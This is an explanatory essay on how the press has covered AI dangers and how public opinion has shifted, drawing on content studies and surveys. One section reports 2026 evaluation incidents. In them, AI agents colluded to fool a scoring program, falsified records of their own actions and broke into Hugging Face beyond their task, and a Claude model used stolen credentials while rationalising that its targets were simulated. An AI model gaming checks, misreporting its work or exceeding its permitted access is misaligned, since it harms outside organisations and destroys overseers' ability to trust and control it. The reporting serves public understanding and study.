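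A stronger reason for optimism is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its owners will want to use it where its lead is greatest and may leave other work to people. But this does not guarantee a good wage. If an AI system costs $10 an hour to run and does a job twice as fast as a person, no employer who can get enough of these systems will pay a person more than $5 an hour to do it. People keep well-paid work only if AI remains scarce or expensive, or if customers prefer a human.

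In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Railways and steam engines had not made horses redundant in the nineteenth century, because people still needed them to carry goods to and from stations. Anyone judging by that record in 1900 would have expected horses to survive the next machine too. The number of horses and mules in the United States peaked at about 26 million around 1918, but tractors and lorries had reduced it to about 3 million by 1960. The comparison shows that a long run of false alarms can end, but workers differ from horses in important ways. They can retrain and vote to tax the owners of machines, and people sometimes prefer human workers for their judgement or company.

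The experience of 2026 is some evidence against the expectation that machines would rapidly replace workers. AI systems proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics that year, and total employment barely changed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now, according to Fairlie and Wu. As the debate over the 47% showed, a system that can do a job's tasks in a test may still be unable to do the job. But companies also need years to reorganise around a new technology, so a large effect could still come later.

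Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by tracking employment and pay. If AI resembles earlier technologies, young people should move into new kinds of entry-level work, and the gap in the payroll data should stop widening. If AI is replacing general ability, the gap should spread to experienced workers and to the less exposed occupations that young people have moved into, and wages should fall along with hiring. Up to June 2026, the ADP data showed no comparable gap for experienced workers and little effect on base pay.

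## How has the press covered AI as a danger, and what has happened since?

Besides lost jobs, the press has linked AI to weapons that choose their own targets, to everyday harms such as biased decisions, surveillance, fraud and disinformation, and to loss of control. Everyday harms have had by far the most coverage. Loss of control has usually made the news after a famous person or a group of researchers issued a warning. In 2026 AI systems did break into other organisations' computers during tests, but they had little in common with the self-aware robots that newspapers had often described.

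### Killer robots and arms races

Imbrie and colleagues compared four frames in American coverage of AI from 2012 to 2020. "Killer Robots" is about weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. "Competition" presents AI as a race between countries or companies. The other two are "Economic Gold Rush", in which AI creates enormous wealth, and "World Without Work".

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
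|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The Killer Robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as Competition, and by 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that worry about military AI had become less prominent. But the frame's 96 uses in 2020 were well above its nine-year average of 53. Its share shrank because the number of AI articles grew so fast, and many of those articles were company press releases, which seldom mention killer robots. PR Newswire used the frame 27 times and Competition 380 times. In the New York Times, Killer Robots was the most common of the four frames, with 121 of 312 uses.

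The category also mixes weapons with loss of control. One of the researchers' examples is a CNN report in which an American general warned of "robots that we don't know how to control". Elon Musk, who had warned about both dangers, was the person these articles mentioned most often. Imbrie and colleagues link the 2015 peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on such weapons. Musk's warnings about superintelligent machines were in the news at about the same time, and the data don't distinguish coverage of one from coverage of the other.

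Attention to these weapons peaked several years before anyone reported their use. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have since used drones that can follow a target on their own once jamming cuts the link to the pilot. People still choose most of the targets, so the weapons in use are less independent than the press's framing implies.

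### Bias, surveillance and fraud

Researchers used software to look for four everyday dangers in 3,098 articles published by the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between January 2010 and May 2021. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one. Bias was the most common, followed by surveillance, then cybercrime and cyberwar, then disinformation. Articles about basic research mentioned these dangers less often than articles about AI in use. The number of articles about governing AI rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The analysis had no category for loss of control, so it doesn't measure how often articles mentioned that danger.

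Ryazanov and colleagues compared press coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after. They used software to label each of 49,120 sentences about AI with the situations it described, such as a statement, a risk or a warning. Linguists call these "semantic frames", which are narrower than news frames. For example, the sentence "Artists warn against AI images" contains a warning regardless of whom the rest of the article blames.

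The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Some of that increase may have occurred because articles mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8), so each had more chances to include a danger. But danger-related labels also rose as a share of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the share for warnings tripled.

The 18 sites gave readers more articles that mentioned danger mainly because they published more about AI overall. The number of these articles rose from about 50 a month (37.7% of 132) to about 377 (44.8% of 842). If only the share mentioning danger had changed, the total would have reached about 59. The true growth may have been smaller, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

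Two coders then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before ChatGPT and about two-thirds afterwards. Much of the shift came from sentences about new methods of fraud and cheating. The share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. When a writer mentions "the dangers of AI" without further explanation, readers cannot tell whether the phrase refers to cheating on homework, human extinction or something else.

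### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to summarise any harms the articles described, and it found harms in 16,312 of them. The table shows the share of those 16,312 articles that mentioned each type of harm.

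| Type of harm | Share of articles describing harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the sample. The figure is rough because the model's labels often differed from those of human coders on which category a harm belonged to. In a check of 1,060 summaries, the researchers judged about 15% of the model's labels plainly wrong. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. Still, the model would have to have missed most of the existential warnings for them to be as common as the everyday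 harms. People who think the press writes about little except extinction are probably remembering the most striking stories.

Political leaning affects which dangers an outlet covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used overlapping data from six countries and compared American outlets that an independent rating site rates as left or right. In this paper, GPT-4o's labels agreed much better with human labels.

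| Type of harm | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing and left-wing outlets described different victims of discrimination, so the high figure for right-wing outlets need not contradict the earlier finding that liberal outlets worried more about social bias. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after face-recognition software misidentified her.

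The same split appeared in coverage of AI's safety failures. Left-wing outlets wrote more about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while right-wing outlets wrote more about systems that might wipe out humanity. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of right-wing outlets' articles about harms mentioned existential harms, compared with 6.8% for left-wing outlets. The American comparison includes only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets. The two papers also share much of their data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

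The everyday harms are the best documented of the three kinds of danger. Dutch tax officials, relying partly on an algorithm, falsely accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. In 2024 criminals used a faked video call to steal about $25 million from the engineering company Arup. Coverage of these harms matches the record closely, partly because journalists helped to uncover such cases, so many articles reported harm that had already happened rather than predicting it.

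Reporters did less well when they looked ahead. Many warned that AI-generated disinformation could decide the 2024 elections. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute later found no evidence that it had measurably changed the American result, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

### How did loss of control reach the news?

In February 2009, a group of leading AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the field's long-term future. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) described them as "impressed and alarmed" and as debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. The caption "Servant now, master later?" appeared under a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in.

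A month later, the panel's chairs gave a much calmer account in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported that members were sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. Some members suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs wrote that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical possibilities and overlooked nearer ones.

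The newspaper had some basis for the alarm. Horvitz told its reporter that the panel wanted to steer technology away from catastrophe, and the article raised the possibility of confining some research to a high-security laboratory. But it also reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of superintelligent machines. A reader would have learned roughly what the panel thought from the full article, but not from the headline and caption alone.

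The panel's confidence did not last. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside the field and had seemed "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear well.

By then celebrities had taken up the subject. In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). That December the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted the physicist as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in answer to a question about the new software that helped him to speak. The BBC also quoted Rollo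 Carpenter, who had built a well-known chatbot and expected people to remain in charge "for a decently long time". It put the warning from Hawking, the more famous speaker, in the headline, although Carpenter was the one who built AI systems.

Hawking reasoned that a machine able to redesign itself would improve faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He did not say that the machine would be conscious or hate anybody, but six months later Markoff (2015) wrote in the New York Times article *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* that Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". The article appeared shortly before a Pentagon contest for rescue robots, many of which fell over. Their clumsiness is good evidence that an army of androids is a long way off, but it is little evidence about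 software that improves itself.

Fast and Horvitz found that the proportion of New York Times articles on AI that mentioned loss of control had been rising for years. But in 2023 the warnings began to come from the people who had built the technology. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

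The BBC's headline attributed the May statement to "experts", and the New York Times attributed it to "industry leaders". Both labels were accurate because the signatories included Hinton and other academics as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But readers may be more inclined to believe a warning from "experts" than one from "industry leaders", whom they may suspect of profiting from it.

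In 2026 some warnings came from people leaving AI companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports reported that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Unlike Hawking, people who gave warnings that autumn could cite something AI systems had already done.

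### Are extinction stories hype?

Critics of the 2023 statements argued that when a company calls its product a danger to humanity, it is also advertising how powerful the product is. Andrew Ng, a founder of the research team Google Brain, accused large technology companies of promoting fear of extinction to win rules that would burden their smaller competitors. Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied to the March letter within days, arguing that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored people AI companies were already harming, such as badly paid workers and artists whose work the companies had taken. An experiment on readers has since found no sign that extinction stories distract them from present harms, but such stories could still distract editors or politicians.

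The marketing theory fits the signatories who were executives raising billions of dollars, but not Hinton, who gave up his job, or academics with no product to sell. The idea that AI could be dangerous is also much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was no such technology to sell. And several of the companies lobbied to weaken laws that would have imposed strict regulation, which would be odd if they wanted such regulation to keep out competitors.

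Surveys show that the concern is common among researchers but far from universal. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and 38% to 51% of respondents answered at least 10%. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

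Reporters were therefore right to treat extinction as a serious expert concern, and the charge that they were simply repeating advertisements is mostly wrong. A company can profit from a true warning, so a speaker's motives justify checking a claim but don't prove it false. But readers can easily take "experts warn of extinction" to mean "experts expect extinction", and most of the experts surveyed thought it unlikely.

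Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, criticizes a different kind of story, which treats AI as a race between companies or nations and crowds out discussion of danger altogether. His main example is coverage of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the public appeared mostly as spectators. One trial is weak evidence, but Imbrie and colleagues' counts support him, since Competition was more than three times as common as Killer Robots. The choice between these framings affects the remedy as well as the mood, because speeding up is the remedy for falling behind in a race but could make the problem worse if AI might escape control.

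### AI agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, reconstructs what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work of fooling the program that scored the test. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this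 was outside their task.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all minor. Much of this effort was meant to defeat a check that the agents believed the scoring program would make, but OpenAI had never built that check.

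Early reports gave a simpler explanation. The Decoder, following OpenAI's first account, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters because stealing answers would have helped individual agents with particular tasks, while understanding the scoring program could have helped all of them cheat.

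The investigators had good access but were not fully independent. They took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free, and the company could remove confidential information from their report. They also admit considering whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. Platformer quotes their warning that they could not rule out that OpenAI's model had lied to them in some of its analysis.

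Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

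In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password or similar credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation.

In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements and blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

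Another model did stop its attack when it identified its target as real, but reruns suggested that this was partly luck. In a rebuilt version of the exercise from the most serious case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A faulty internet connection is therefore not the whole explanation. Anthropic was assessing its own products, so its more reassuring findings need outside confirmation. It has agreed to let METR investigate.

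### What did the coverage get right?

The 2009 New York Times article now looks more far-sighted than its headline. It reported the researchers' fear that criminals would use software that could pass for a human voice, as fraudsters now do. It also mentioned computer viruses that nobody could stop. Horvitz and Selman expected future malicious software to learn, reason and act secretly, though they imagined a person or a hostile government directing it.

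Newspapers were also right to report the more general warning, that AI systems might one day act in ways their makers had not permitted and would not notice in time. The picture that often went with that warning was much less accurate:

| | Familiar picture | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Robots, or one vast mind | About 1,200 pieces of software | One model working alone each time |
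| Apparent aim | To harm or rule people | To get a passing score | To finish an exercise |
| Attitude to the rules | Open rebellion | Acknowledged that the attack was outside the task | Mostly explained away signs that the target was real |
| Concealment | Varies | Some falsified records | None found |

Both companies' models had been trained to succeed at tasks, and they kept trying after the permitted methods failed. They needed neither hatred of humans nor a body to do damage. People whose idea of dangerous AI came from Terminator pictures could have read an accurate account of these incidents without recognizing the danger. The pictures may also have made them too easily reassured by evidence that machines are not conscious, which does not show that machines will stay within their instructions.

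These incidents were failures of control, but not the lasting loss of control that Hawking feared. For several days OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions, and no one stopped them. But the runs ended, and there is no sign that the agents kept themselves going afterwards. Anthropic found no goals in its models beyond the exercises.

### Do the incidents show that AI could cause extinction?

The people who studied the incidents disagree about how much they reveal. *Import AI 471*, by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote that the OpenAI case felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Part of her reason was that agents often helped one another when it didn't benefit their own tasks. Patel used her remark that this might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get" as the heading for the interview *Ajeya Cotra*. Anthropic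 called its own incidents serious, but described them as more severe cases of known problems rather than a new kind.

Cotra's 50% is her sense of how far AI has moved from ordinary cheating on tests towards taking control of a company and then of much more, not the probability of a takeover. Nobody knows whether the remaining steps are harder than those already taken. To cause extinction, AI systems would probably have to do three things that none did in 2026: keep running on computers that people could not switch off, pursue an aim long after any task had ended, and gain the means to kill on a vast scale.

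The setting also limits what the incidents can prove, because both companies had asked their models to hack and Anthropic had removed the safeguards it uses in its public products. Such behaviour is less likely in ordinary tasks, such as helping with a spreadsheet. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed that its models would behave this badly, so good results on other tests are less reassuring than they seemed.

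How much the incidents should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader expected. Suppose a reader puts the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks incidents like these are twice as likely in a world heading for one as in a world that is not. The odds then rise from 5:95 to 10:95, a probability of about 9.5%. If the incidents are ten times as likely in the dangerous world, the probability rises to about 34%. A reader who thinks powerful but harmless AI would have produced the same incidents just as often should stay at 5%. Researchers agree on most of what the agents did, but not on how to choose among these numbers.

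## Does coverage change what the public believes about AI?

People who read a story about AI often give slightly different opinions of AI a few minutes later. Researchers have not shown how long the change lasts or how much of the public's current unease comes from the press.

The months after ChatGPT's release show why the second question is hard to answer. In December 2022, 38% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By August 2023, the share was 52%. Coverage of AI grew several-fold in the same months. The coverage may have worried readers, but their worries may also have prompted some of it, and ChatGPT may have caused both increases.

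The best way to separate these explanations is to assign stories to readers at random. Surveying the same people twice is a weaker method, but it can show whether they followed the news before they changed their minds. A single survey shows only that people who follow the news hold different opinions from people who don't.

### What happens when researchers choose the story?

In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) had 1,151 Germans each read one short mock newspaper article about robots that work beside people in factories. Each article dealt with jobs, safety or workers' autonomy, and was either positive or negative. Participants then gave their opinion of such robots in general.

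Readers noticed the slant, and found the negative articles much more frightening. Their general opinions differed far less:

| Opinion of the robots, out of 100 | After a negative article | After a positive article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 61.4 | 5.6 |
| Benefits | 62.8 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| Overall value | 56.8 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

The paper labels the first row "perceived risks", but the answers to individual questions show that a higher score means safer. The gaps equal about 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. Everyone in the experiment read an article, so the results cannot show whether the good news reassured people or the bad news worried them.

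The articles differed in their factual claims as well as their framing. One stated that severe injuries could fall by 30%, and its counterpart that they could rise by 30%, so the experiment does not isolate a framing effect in the strict sense. This difference also makes the small gaps more striking, because a reader who fully believed either article had good reason to change their mind about safety.

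The paper's other main conclusion is doubtful. Brauner and his co-authors write that negative articles make risk a "dealbreaker", so that benefits count for less among people who see high risk. But they ran the calculation on safety scores and seem to have reversed the sign of only some of the results when they relabelled safety as risk. If the signs are made consistent, their figures suggest that after a negative article, benefits counted for more among people who saw high risk.

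Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that stories about extinction draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the style consistent across groups.

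The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, about 7% of the scale's range, and by 0.25 points in the third, about 6%. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of only about 3%, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

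Reading about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they saw.

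These ratings are a fair test of whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. They are a weaker test of whether one danger distracts politicians from another, because a person can rate every danger highly, but a parliament has time to deal with only a few.

Coverage may also change what people believe without changing what they do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure for regulation. They report that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a headline can make extinction seem more possible without leading readers to push for regulation.

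Longer reading can have a clearer effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards these readers were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. For the first change, the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, is overwhelming evidence that opinions changed, but it does not measure how much.

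The same readers showed little or no change in their expectations about AI replacing workers. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, perhaps because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading. The articles worsened readers' general view of AI more clearly than they changed beliefs about specific dangers. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered to match.

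The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms such as "how they think". The choice of words made little or no difference to their opinions. This weakens the case that headlines about "electronic brains" misled the public in 1946, though readers then had no existing idea of what a computer was.

Pictures may affect public opinion of AI less than technologists fear. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) reports a nationally representative American survey experiment. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films made no difference. Most adults had probably seen such films already, so one more picture could add little, and the experiment cannot show whether decades of Terminator pictures had an effect.

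A weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers paid or recruited people to read something and questioned them soon afterwards. None reports asking the same people again weeks later. In everyday life, those people might have skipped the article, soon forgotten it or read another that contradicted it. They might also have read many similar articles, and no experiment on AI coverage has tried to reproduce that repeated exposure.

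### Do people who follow the news think differently?

Paul Brewer of the University of Delaware and his co-authors tracked opinions of AI with a nationally representative panel survey. Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. Following technology news also predicted how people's support for AI changed, while watching science fiction did so only under some conditions.

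A later survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images found the same double pattern (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025, *Artists or art thieves?*). People who followed technology news or watched science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but also more likely to expect these programs to take jobs. News and fiction may give people more to say on both sides. If so, a single score for "attitude to AI" would miss much of their effect.

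It is also possible that neither had any effect. People who like technology read about it, and they would probably support AI art even if they had never opened a newspaper. A panel survey reduces this problem because researchers can account for each person's earlier opinion. It can't remove the problem, since enthusiasts may both read more and change their opinions differently from other people when a new product appears.

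*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a direct comparison of coverage and opinion over time. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and about 1,500 in the summer of 2023, asking how acceptable it was to use AI in seven kinds of decision. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. AI's share of Swiss news roughly tripled.

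With attitudes measured on only two dates, almost anything else that happened in the 17 months between them could explain the change. The researchers counted how much the Swiss press wrote about AI but did not measure whether the coverage was hopeful or alarmed. They suggest that public discussion probably influenced attitudes, but they did not test this. Switzerland would be a good place to test it, because its German, French and Italian speakers read different newspapers. If acceptance fell furthest where coverage had grown most or become most negative, the case for a media effect would be much stronger.

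Some reviewers credit the press with more influence than the research supports. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, cites Fast and Horvitz for its claim that long-term research "confirms" that changes in tone influence public sentiment. But Fast and Horvitz did not test whether coverage changed anyone's opinion.

Comparisons between countries can at most suggest that coverage changes what people believe about AI. A study that Biały and colleagues cite put support for AI at 84.5% in India and 43.4% in France. Piper and Pearman found that Indian newspapers are also much more favourable to AI than American ones. But Indians may have good reasons to expect more from new technology, such as a fast-growing economy, and their newspapers may simply reflect that expectation.

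### What do Americans think of AI now?

Unfavourable opinions of AI clearly outnumber favourable ones in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen participants, leaving out polls that anyone could join, and all five found more negative views than positive. The table shows results from three of the pollsters, including answers to a second pair of questions from Quinnipiac University (2026).

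| Pollster and date (2026) | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Quinnipiac, March (separate questions) | 1,397 | 80% very or somewhat concerned | 35% very or somewhat excited |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society | 2% "extremely good" for society |

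The size of concern's lead over excitement depends heavily on how the question is asked. Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. Quinnipiac asks about concern and excitement separately, and the shares reporting each add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans feel both. Pew's 9% counts only people who are more excited than concerned, so the share who see anything exciting in AI is higher.

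Poll questions about extinction need the most care to interpret. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the question itself introduces the danger, and someone who thinks it remote can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about the end of humanity. The answers do not show that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe or would put it ahead of other worries.

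Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In February 2026, 63% thought it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, AP-NORC found that 64% thought it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

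Between those two polls, newspapers reported that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems and that a researcher had left Anthropic with a warning about extinction. If alarming news moved this opinion quickly, the October figure should have been clearly higher. The two pollsters asked slightly different questions, and Pew let people answer "not sure". The comparison could therefore hide a change of several points, but it is still evidence against a large one.

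### Why did opinion sour?

The timing of the change rules out some explanations. In November 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited, according to a summary by the polling firm SSRS, although Pew worded the question a little differently then. The figure was almost the same a year later, and nearly all of the rise came in the eight months to August 2023. The figure has barely moved since: Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

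Personal experience explains little of the jump in worry, because only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT by July 2023. Most of the people who became more worried must have learned about the new systems second-hand, from the news, social media or people they knew. This is the best reason to think coverage played some part. Americans also depended on second-hand accounts of computers in 1963.

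Since then, far more people have tried AI without coming to like it. In the United States, the share who used it daily in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, including Argentina, France and Japan, weekly use of generative AI nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 34%. By 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, yet Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that more people expected AI to have a bad effect on them than a good one.

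Many studies find that people who know AI better like it more, probably in part because enthusiasts try new products first. Using a product can also expose its faults. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 51% used AI for research, but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

Fear for jobs better explains the more recent changes. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, who had become more sceptical about its effect on jobs, among other things. Young adults' employment has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. Older people generally follow the news more closely, so if newspapers had caused the cooling, it should probably have been strongest among them. Young people may be reacting to their own and their friends' searches for work, though social media could have spread the same fear.

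Gallup's pattern also differs from Pew's, which shows no improvement after 2023. The most likely reason is that the two organisations ask about different things. Someone can decide that AI does less harm than they expected and still be more concerned than excited about its future.

Data centres also arrived too late to explain the jump of 2023, but they have since given people a local reason to dislike AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. Higher electricity costs were the main concern of 29%, ahead of job losses at 21%. The list of possible concerns also included blackouts, so the pollster may have steered people towards electricity.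 People can learn about a rising bill without reading the news, but they may need the news to connect the increase with AI.

Distrust of the companies and governments that run AI systems probably matters as well. Biały and colleagues found that trust in institutions tends to carry over to the AI they use. In Taiwan, for example, people with little confidence in government and business also trusted AI less. This can explain why some people were always warier than others, but it can explain the 2023 jump only if trust in technology companies collapsed in the same eight months, or if the companies became much more visible as the owners of AI.

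Fiction has the same problem with timing, because Americans had watched films about murderous computers for decades before 2023. The films may have supplied a story that ChatGPT suddenly made believable, but that is hard to test. The surveys that link science fiction to support for AI art at least show that science fiction viewers are not simply more frightened of AI.

Partisan news does not explain much of the overall level of concern either. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a small gap given how differently left-wing and right-wing outlets describe its dangers. The outlets may have more effect on which dangers their readers fear than on how fearful they are.

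### Have the media misled the public about what experts think?

AI experts view AI more favourably than the public does. In a Pew report from April 2025, 56% of American experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. Technologists sometimes treat this gap as a measure of how badly the press has informed people.

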